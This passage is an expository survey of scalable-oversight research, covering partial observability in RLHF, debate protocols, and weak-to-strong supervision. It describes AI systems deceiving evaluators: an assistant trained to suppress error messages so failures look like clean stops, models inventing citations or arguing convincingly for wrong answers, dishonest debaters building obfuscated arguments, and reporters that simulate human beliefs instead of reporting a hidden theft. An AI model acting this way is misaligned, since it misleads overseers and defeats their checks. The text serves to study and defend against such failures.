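Suppose first that evaluators see everything and compare two runs of an agent according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A run's *return* is its total reward. Under this formula, each difference in return gives a different probability of preferring one run to the other, so the learner can infer the difference from how often evaluators prefer each run. With unlimited comparisons, the learner can therefore determine every return up to an added constant, which doesn't affect how the runs compare.

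*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from this result but drops the assumption that the evaluator sees everything that happened. The evaluator sees only an *observation*, such as a log file, and assigns a probability to each run that could have produced it. The evaluator then compares the average returns under these beliefs, using the same formula as before. This model is optimistic, because real people are less consistent.

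Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as judgments of whole runs, even though the evaluator saw only part of each. It therefore learns how good each run looks to the evaluator and gives the highest rating to the policy with the best apparent return.

### An assistant that can hide error messages

An AI assistant installs graphics drivers on a computer and may then try to install CUDA, a program that needs them. The evaluator reads only the log. The return is 1 if the assistant installs just the drivers, 11 if it also installs CUDA successfully, and −4 if the CUDA installation fails.

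The assistant can also suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure has a return of −5. But the log of a hidden failure looks exactly like the log of an assistant that stopped after installing the drivers.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees only the drivers in the log thinks a hidden failure is as likely as an early stop. The evaluator then values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than a visible failure.

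| Policy | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF will train the assistant to hide its errors. If the evaluator were more suspicious and thought a hidden failure was more than 5/6 likely, the ambiguous log would look worse to the evaluator than a visible failure, and RLHF would find the right policy.

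Suspicion doesn't always help, though. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. Trying it openly has an average return of −2.5, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that such a log conceals a failure will value stopping at −4.4. RLHF then trains the assistant to attempt the installation openly, because doing so shows that it isn't hiding anything. If the suspicion is below 5/6, RLHF trains it to attempt the installation and hide the errors. No level of suspicion leads to the right policy at this success rate, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, whereas a hidden attempt produces it only 90% of the time and otherwise produces a visible success.

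The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because the evaluator could then calculate the policy's average return without reading any logs. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The two failures have names. A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its *underestimation error* is the same thing in the other direction. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows

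- *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better, and
- *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower and its true return is lower.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation. In the table, it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. The definition requires only that the policy creates false beliefs and that training favours it for looking good, whether or not the policy intends to deceive.

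The hopeless installation is an example of overjustification. It lowers the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0, but it also lowers the true return by 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. If the student spends the whole hour going through last week's work, the adviser will be well informed, but they won't have discussed what to do next.

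Lang and colleagues proved that these are the only two ways to fail, in the following sense. Suppose each run always produces the same observation, the policy that RLHF rates highest is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not one that RLHF rates highest. Then RLHF's policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that for every policy,

apparent return = true return + average overestimation − average underestimation.

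The policy RLHF learns has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy but a lower true return, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true return is overjustification.

The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

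### What stays unknown when the evaluator's beliefs are known

A learner could try to correct for an evaluator's partial view by modelling what the evaluator believes, but even if the learner knows those beliefs exactly, the feedback may not be enough.

If two outcomes look alike to an evaluator who thinks they are equally likely, the evaluator's comparisons show only the average of their values. If that average is 2, the outcomes could be worth 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 104 and −100, and the feedback would be the same. A learner that settles on the last pair will give up almost anything to get the first outcome.

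In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the feedback can't rule out that success with suppressed errors is worth far more than ordinary success. If the learner infers that it is, it will train the assistant to hide errors, even though the learner's model of the evaluator is correct.

In general, the returns of all possible runs form a list G. The evaluator's beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each run, so BG lists how good each observation looks. The feedback determines only BG, up to a constant. Adding a list G′ to G doesn't change the feedback if BG′ = 0. The lists with BG′ = 0 form the *kernel* of B, written ker B. In the example with two outcomes, B has the single row (½, ½), and its kernel contains (−4, 4), which is the difference between the first two pairs of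 values.

But not every list of returns is possible, because a return is the sum of the rewards for the states along the way. (Later rewards may count for less.) Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each run. The returns that some reward function can produce form the *image* of Γ, written im Γ. What remains unknown is therefore

ker B ∩ im Γ,

the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that would leave the feedback the same. If this set contains only zero, the feedback determines all returns up to a constant. For example, if rewards count equally at every step and two runs visit the same states in a different order, their returns must be equal. The values 4 and 0 are then impossible, and an average of 2 means that both runs are worth 2.

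In a second example, the feedback does determine the returns. The assistant installs Python, which is worth 1, and may then install NumPy, a Python library. NumPy adds 5 if the installation succeeds and subtracts 1 if it fails. This time, failures always appear in the log, but successes appear only if the assistant asks for a detailed log, which subtracts 1 because it tries the evaluator's patience. A log that shows only Python may mean that the assistant stopped there or that it successfully installed NumPy without asking for a detailed log.

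The learner can work out the value of Python alone from unambiguous runs. Failing to install NumPy without Python is worth −1, and installing Python but then failing to install NumPy is worth 0, so Python is worth 1. If the evaluator is 90% sure that the ambiguous log came from a quiet success, the log looks worth 5.5 to them. The learner can then solve 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, where x is the value of a quiet success, and get x = 6. This relies on the structural assumption that rewards add up, so that Python is worth the same in every run.

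### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four cases where standard RLHF fails. The evaluators were simulated, and the learner knew their beliefs exactly.

| Task and success rate | Evaluator's belief about the ambiguous log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
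| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops after Python | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with a detailed log | Installs quietly (best) |

The correction led to the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first because the feedback leaves the returns ambiguous. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. They also constructed an example in which some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

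In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues proved that if there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to it. By contrast, Skalse and Abate found that even a tiny mistake in the assumed discount factor can ruin the inference.

However, the constant of proportionality can be large. If the evaluator is 90% sure of a quiet success and the learner assumes 85%, the learner will infer that a quiet success is worth 6.3 instead of 6. If the evaluator is only 10% sure and the learner assumes 5%, the learner will infer a value of 11, even though its assumption is again off by five percentage points. The second error is larger because an evaluator who thinks quiet successes are unlikely gives feedback that contains little information about their value.

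Where ambiguity remains, the learner needs other information. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap evaluations with a few expensive ones in which the evaluator sees everything, and using the expensive ones as trusted data. Evaluators could also question the model about what it did, if there were a reliable way to get truthful answers from it.

### Beliefs about features

No evaluator assigns probabilities to every possible run of a complicated program. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole. Each feature has a value to the evaluator, who scores a piece of code by adding up the values of the features they believe it has. The learner knows which features the code really has and which ones the evaluator believes it has, but not the features' values.

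Suppose an evaluator overlooks a security hole in a piece of valid code and gives the code a score of 3. If the evaluator misses the holes in all of the examples, their scores contain no information about how bad security holes are. A learner could even conclude that security holes are good.

If the evaluator scores one more piece of valid code, notices its security hole and gives it −7, the learner can infer that validity is worth 3 and a security hole −10. The first piece of code should therefore also have scored −7. The evaluator still overlooks the first hole, but this does no harm because the learner knows about the oversight.

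More generally, the feedback determines all returns if every real combination of features can be produced by adding and subtracting the combinations that evaluators *believe* they see. Evaluators may make many mistakes, but they must sometimes notice each kind of problem that matters.

Knowledge about what people value can make up for missing observations. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid to press a button, and the evaluator looks at the grid from below, so the upper and lower rows look the same. The learner is told in advance that only pressing can earn a reward, but the feedback would still not determine the values if a press could be worth more in one row than in the other. Adding the assumption that rotating or mirroring the whole scene doesn't change its value removes this ambiguity.

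The learner can work without the evaluator's exact list of features if it has a larger model of the evaluator that can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré propose to build this larger model from the internal activity of a capable AI model. One version of the AI would process what really happened. Another would imitate the evaluator's understanding, perhaps because it is prompted to think like a typical evaluator or because it is an earlier, less capable version. The learner would fit values to the second version's features and apply them to the first version's.

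This proposal was untested when they published it, and they acknowledge that its weakest point is the assumption that the imitation has the same blind spots as the evaluator. The proposal is simpler when information is missing for everyone, as with a hidden error message. The developers would then train the reward model on exactly what the evaluator saw and apply it to complete runs afterward.

### Do real models learn to mislead evaluators?

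Evaluators who see everything may still lack the time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for time-limited evaluators to spot. In one task, a model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

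For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public website. For the programs, they used an automatic check of whether the program passed the two easiest tests. They chose this check because it resembled how people judged programs in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
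|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the answers were correct barely more often. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and even incorrect ones often passed all the evaluators' tests. The evaluators put in no less effort than before. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

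These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments and ran it again, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Real people did approve the wrong answers counted in the table, but those figures are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

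*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared a model before and after RLHF. More than 80% of the model's answers got the top rating afterward, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements, and used more empty rhetoric and weasel words.

Citations are a natural test, because an evaluator who doesn't look them up can't tell a real one from an invented one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% for models trained only to predict text and 56.7% for models with further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the models with further training but not in the three original models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. A simple preference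 model that used only surface features of the citations scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because those answers contained more citations.

Naboulsi also predicted that further training would raise the rate most where inventing a citation is most tempting, but it did not. The models may simply have been following the instruction to cite something. To show that the reward is the cause, someone would have to change it during training and see whether the invented citations change too.

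## Judging answers too hard to check by debate between AI systems

An evaluator can see a whole answer and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Few people could check a thousand-page proof in an afternoon, and some answers may be too hard for any human expert to check. If developers train a model on such an evaluator's approval, the model learns to give answers that look right. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check directly, and debate is one of the best-known methods.

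### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two models argue in front of a human judge. Both models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the model that gave the most useful true information, so one model wins and the other loses. Developers train the models by having them debate each other repeatedly, much as Go programs learn by playing against themselves. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate.

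Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One model answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali", which sounds warmer. The first model says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument, in which each model attacks the weakest point it can find, rather than a full comparison of the two places.

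A debate can also settle a question that would take the judge too long to work through. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. The right answer is 18, but one model, the *claimant*, answers 19. The claimant must then split the range in half and give a count for each half. The other model, the *critic*, picks the half it disputes, and the claimant has to split that half in the same way.

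| Disputed range | Claimant's count | True count | Claimant's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

The claimant is now committed to saying that 51 is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and that 51 is 3 × 17. Two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total, so whenever the claimant's total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and the critic can pick that half. If the claimant says 18 and counts correctly, the critic has no wrong count to pick. For the numbers up to a billion, the debate would take 30 splits instead of six.

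### What debate can settle in theory

Theorists usually call a computation feasible if its running time is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge with polynomial time who sees only one model's answer can settle the questions in NP, whose right answers come with a short, checkable proof. Irving and colleagues showed that with a debate of polynomially many statements, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. They include counting the primes in a huge range and working out who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

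The proof relies on the two models taking turns. The first model can win if there is a statement it can make such that, for every reply by the second model, there is a further statement it can make, and so on, until the judge agrees with the first model. Every PSPACE question can be written in this "there is … for every …" form.

The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation of about a million steps, each combining two bits into one. The claimant writes down the result of every step, and the critic names one that is wrong. The judge reads that step's number, which takes 20 bits, and its two inputs and claimed result, which take one bit each. That makes 23 bits in total, and a computation of a billion steps would need only 33. For any question in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge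 must read grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

These results assume that both models play perfectly, however much computing that takes, and that the judge is right about the small steps at the end. Irving and colleagues hoped that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

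Real models have limited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this gives a dishonest debater a powerful strategy, the *obfuscated argument*. The debater splits a question into parts so that at least one is wrong but neither side can tell which.

Suppose two models are debating whether a 617-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both models that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest model claims the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The critic knows that one of these statements is false, but it would have to find a factor to know which. If it guesses, and guesses again each time the range is split further, it will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor.

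The judge can't believe a critic just for saying that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a long, correct argument. Whether or not the critic is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument and a critic who can't identify the flaw. Checking a step is unlikely to help, because the step will almost certainly be right even if the argument is flawed.

Barnes and Christiano considered the factoring example too simple to be a real threat, since an honest critic might convince the judge that factoring is unusually hard. They worried more about debates between people on physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. For every problem they studied, it seemed possible to build flawed arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones.

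They also give a recipe in which the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer. If the answer is wrong and the debater does this with ten independent subclaims, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. The judge will almost certainly have accepted something false, which makes the wrong answer easy to defend. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and its opponent may not know either.

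Checking steps at random works only for some arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a single flaw ruins it, the judge must check 900 of them for a 90% chance of finding the flaw. But if the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 100 steps are flawed, 22 random checks give the same chance of finding one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

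### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prevent obfuscation by making the claimant write out every step in a form that a person could check. The critic checks the whole argument and points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest model's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. A dishonest claimant can no longer simply assert that there is no factor below X. It would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would take far too long.

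People don't always agree about a step, so the claimant states how likely a person is to accept it. Suppose the claimant is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out one study on the grounds that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in it. If the critic disputes this, human raters look at the study. The claimant wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 75%.

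Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires a number K such that changing every probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows like K². In the worst case K is as large as T, and the method saves nothing. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, so the theorem describes how the number of judgements grows but doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many are needed.

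This remedy requires long arguments. A model that writes software would have to explain every piece of its code in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Some knowledge may not fit this format at all. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify.

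### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims step by step but change who has to find the error. A *prover* splits a claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover must then identify a probability that is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If neither model can locate the flaw in a false argument, the prover can't show that any of the probabilities is unreasonable, and the estimator wins.

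The debate goes as follows. Whatever the prover earns, the estimator loses.

1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The prover earns a small reward in proportion to the probability that the estimator gave to the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
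3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the claim itself. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover earns a reward proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 start again with that subclaim.
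5. After the last split, the judge decides whether the chosen subclaim is true. The prover earns or pays the difference between this verdict (1 or 0) and the estimator's probability.

(In the actual protocol, random draws replace some of these probabilities, which leaves the average rewards the same.)

The method needs arguments that are *stable*. An argument is stable with constant ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of all studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Reversing the majority means overturning a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. The argument is therefore stable with ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim about the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

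The rewards grow by a factor of ρ from each stage to the next. With ρ = 4 and a single split, they have weights of 1/16 in step 1, 1/4 in step 3 and 1 in step 5. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the prover says so, but the estimator dishonestly gives a probability of 20%. This costs the prover 0.8/16 = 0.05. The prover then says that 20% is too low and splits the claim. The estimator has two main options:

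- It can give honest probabilities for the subclaims. These imply that the claim is certain, and the prover earns (1 − 0.2)/4 = 0.20.
- It can give probabilities that again imply 20%. Because the argument is stable, at least one of them must be off by 0.8/4 = 0.20 or more. The prover picks that subclaim, the judge confirms the truth, and the prover earns at least 0.20.

Either way the estimator loses more than it gained, so it does best by being honest. This is the idea behind the *completeness* half of the main theorem. If the argument is stable, an honest prover who knows the answer to every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average whatever the estimator does, where d is the number of splits.

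The *soundness* half is about dishonest provers. Suppose an argument rests on 100 subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither model can identify it. The estimator can assign each subclaim an equal chance of being the false one. The conclusion then has a probability of zero, although each subclaim is individually 99% likely. If the prover picks a subclaim and challenges 99% as too low, it gains 0.01 with a probability of 99% and loses 0.99 with a probability of 1%, for an average gain of zero.

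Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can do this in general. For any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. The prover's average reward is then at most

(probability that the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

so the prover can earn more only by answering more questions correctly. The error η can be as small as one likes, but halving it makes the limit on the estimator's computation four times as large. That limit also grows like q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in one split. This is 128 for two subclaims and about ten billion for ten, so a prover with 100 subclaims would have to introduce them in stages.

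### When every step matters

Suppose that 100 subclaims are all true, that the conclusion needs every one of them, and that the estimator treats them as independent. If it gives each subclaim a probability of 0.99, it will give the conclusion a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it gives each 0.98, the conclusion's estimated probability falls to about 13%.

None of these estimates is far off. With the same weights as before, a dishonest estimator that starts with 13% gains about 0.05 in step 1. The prover can then pick any subclaim, but it earns only 0.02 when the judge confirms it. The estimator gains more than the prover, so the correct argument loses. Setting ρ to 100 would prevent this, but the reward in step 1 would then have a weight of 1/10,000, and each debate would contribute very little to training.

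The protocol has to reject correct but unstable arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones. If one of 100 subclaims has a hidden flaw, an honest estimator will also give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Instability therefore makes the method less useful but doesn't cause it to accept false arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that conclusions drawn from many uncertain pieces of evidence will often be stable, while mathematical proofs often won't be. They suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims.

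The current definition of stability comes from a July 2026 revision that corrected an error in the main theorem. The earlier version used the *conditional* probability of a subclaim given the answers to others, whereas the revision uses the *marginal* probability of each subclaim alone. This fits the protocol because the prover picks one subclaim at a time, so the next round tests only that subclaim's marginal probability. The definition also covers every way the errors might be related. For example, with 100 subclaims at 99% each, the conclusion has a probability of 37% if the errors are independent but zero if exactly one subclaim is always false.

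Stability can greatly reduce the amount of training needed. Suppose each claim splits into ten subclaims, three levels deep. A critic that picks subclaims at random needs about 10³ = 1,000 debates to find a single hidden flaw. With ρ = 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4³ = 64 debates before training gets a useful signal.

However, the guarantee for the trained models depends on strong assumptions. With these numbers, the theorem guarantees that the prover is right on more than 95% of questions only if each of its two conditions, stability and a prover that knows the subclaims, fails on no more than one question in 25,600. It also assumes that training reaches a point where the estimator responds nearly as well as possible to the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times per prover update, but ordinary training may still not reach that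 point.

### How much communication agreement needs

A debate produces a verdict on one question, but developers may want people and AI systems to agree about many objectives at once. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asked how much they must communicate to do so. In this model, N agents, some human and some artificial, start with different beliefs about M objectives. They exchange messages until any two agents' estimates for each objective are very likely to differ by at most ε. In some cases this takes at least on the order of

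M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, however clever and well informed the agents are. Doubling the number of agents makes the bound four times as large.

For a short list of objectives this is very little. With ten objectives, five agents and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives about 1,700 bits, ignoring a constant factor. The bound is much higher for agents that first work out a shared set of starting beliefs by a standard method, if each bit they receive can change their beliefs only by a limited factor. It then becomes

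M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of possible situations and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. With a billion situations and ν = 0.1, the same ten objectives and five agents need about 25 billion bits. Nayebi concludes that developers should settle on a small set of values and concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety.

These bounds are consistent with a judge who reads only 23 bits, because they describe worst cases and require all the agents to end up with similar estimates. The judge in a debate needs only one yes/no answer, and it doesn't matter what the debaters believe. Agents who reach similar estimates might also all be wrong.

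### Experiments with weaker judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate with a judge that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge was an image classifier trained on randomly chosen bright pixels. An honest player and a liar, who could both see the whole image, took turns revealing pixels. In one version, the liar had to name a digit at the start. In the other, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

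| Pixels | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, any wrong digit counts | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit accounted for about two thirds of the total gain with four pixels and about half with six. Part of that improvement came simply from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. However, the honest player got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the judge had a form of trusted data that few real debates have. The lies that succeeded mostly matched errors this judge was prone to make, such as taking a 4 for a 9.

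Later experiments used language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate. But in *Confirmation Bias* (January 2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show that simple oversight methods help. They found that the human evaluators knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results. This advantage will shrink as models improve. An evaluator who knows more than the models is also a poor stand-in for the judge that debate is meant to help, so the earlier successes are weaker evidence than they seemed.

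Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, tested whether imperfect judges can pick the right answer from several candidates, a simpler setup than debate. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, wrote eight solutions to each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the problems, and at least one of the eight attempts was right for 79.0%. Model-based judges that rejected bad solutions and compared the rest in pairs reached 76.4%, which is 78% of the gain possible from always picking a correct solution when there was one.

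A judge that is only slightly better than chance can reliably pick the better of two solutions if it votes many times. If it picks correctly with probability ½ + σ and its votes are independent, the majority of r votes is wrong with probability at most exp(−2rσ²). About 285 votes bring this below 1% when σ = 0.09, and about 1,440 when σ = 0.04. In a test with another model's solutions, giving the judge more information about the software raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09, and the judge recovered 40% of the possible gain instead of 24%. But if σ is negative, more votes make the wrong choice more likely. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also report that a judge with the wrong preferences can lower performance.

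### When the judge is systematically wrong

Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate firmly believes that 51 is prime. A model that answers 18 will lose, because its opponent can steer the debate to 51, while a model that answers 19 and counts 51 as a prime will win. Perfect play therefore leads to 19, the answer the judge would have reached by checking all 64 numbers alone, so debate saves the judge time but doesn't correct the mistaken belief.

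How much harm this does depends on the question. The mistake about 51 wouldn't matter if the question were whether there are more than 15 primes up to 64. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, states the assumption as a requirement that the whole procedure be safe when real people supply every human judgement it calls for. A procedure that counts many separate judgements can meet this requirement even if people get a few of them wrong, but one that needs every judgement to be right can't.

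In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that judges might accept false statements they already believed and reject sound arguments against them. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, training people to judge, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably. A vote removes only the mistakes that judges don't share. Identifying the questions people judge unreliably would help more, but it requires some trusted answers to check the judges against.

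A judge's error rate on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of its error rate in debates, because the debaters choose which question the judge gets. A judge who is wrong about one claim in a thousand could be wrong in most debates if the debaters learn which claim that is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper also notes that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. If twenty studies reuse data from the same patients, for example, a judge may be right about each study and still put too much trust in the twenty together.

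Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) left open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions. They distinguished errors on a random set of questions from errors on an arbitrary set of limited size. Random errors would be easier to handle, but a shared human bias causes errors on particular kinds of questions, and training rewards the debaters for finding those questions.

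## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Debate is a way to get better verdicts from a limited judge. Developers can also leave the supervisor's labels as they are, train a more capable model on them, and hope it learns the task without the supervisor's mistakes.

Suppose the restaurant guide trains a very capable model on labels from one moderator, who assumes that any review with a small complaint is honest. The model could learn to predict whether a review is paid, or whether this moderator would call it paid. The second rule fits every label, while the first disagrees with the labels on paid reviews that contain a complaint. If the guide trains only on reviews without complaints, both rules fit equally well.

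More labels from this moderator would average out random slips, but they won't reveal that the moderator is wrong to treat complaints as a sure sign of honesty, because the labels would be exactly the same if the moderator were right.

### Direct translator or human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this ambiguity with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. Part of the system is a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief is going to put a fake screen in front of the camera, the model needs information about the screen to predict the picture correctly. The owners therefore want to train an add-on, the *reporter*, that uses the model's internal information to answer questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?"

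The owners can label only situations they understand, and two different reporters fit those labels. A *direct translator* finds the diamond's location in the model's internal description and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the camera picture and gives that answer. The two reporters give identical answers in training if the owners never make a mistake. Otherwise, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes. But only the direct translator would report a theft that the owners can't see.

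Better data helps up to a point. A trusted colleague could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result correctly, even where the trick would fool everyone else. But a reporter could also fit these labels by simulating a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still fail when the AI system uses a trick that no person would think of. Christiano and colleagues argue that the same problem can remain even if people have honest AI assistants to help them understand the vault.

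The owners could also change which reporters training favours, for example by penalising complexity. Simulating a person requires a model of human reasoning, while translating may require only a few links between concepts. But if the predictor describes the vault atom by atom, translating becomes more complex while simulating a person does not, so the penalty may favour the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but a bad reporter can satisfy this rule by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

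Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their arguments therefore show only that the labels don't determine whether ordinary training produces human simulators. The outcome depends on what the strong model already represents and on which solutions training favours.

### The experiments of 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for an answer by experiment. They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

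(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the performance of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student gets 70% right and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

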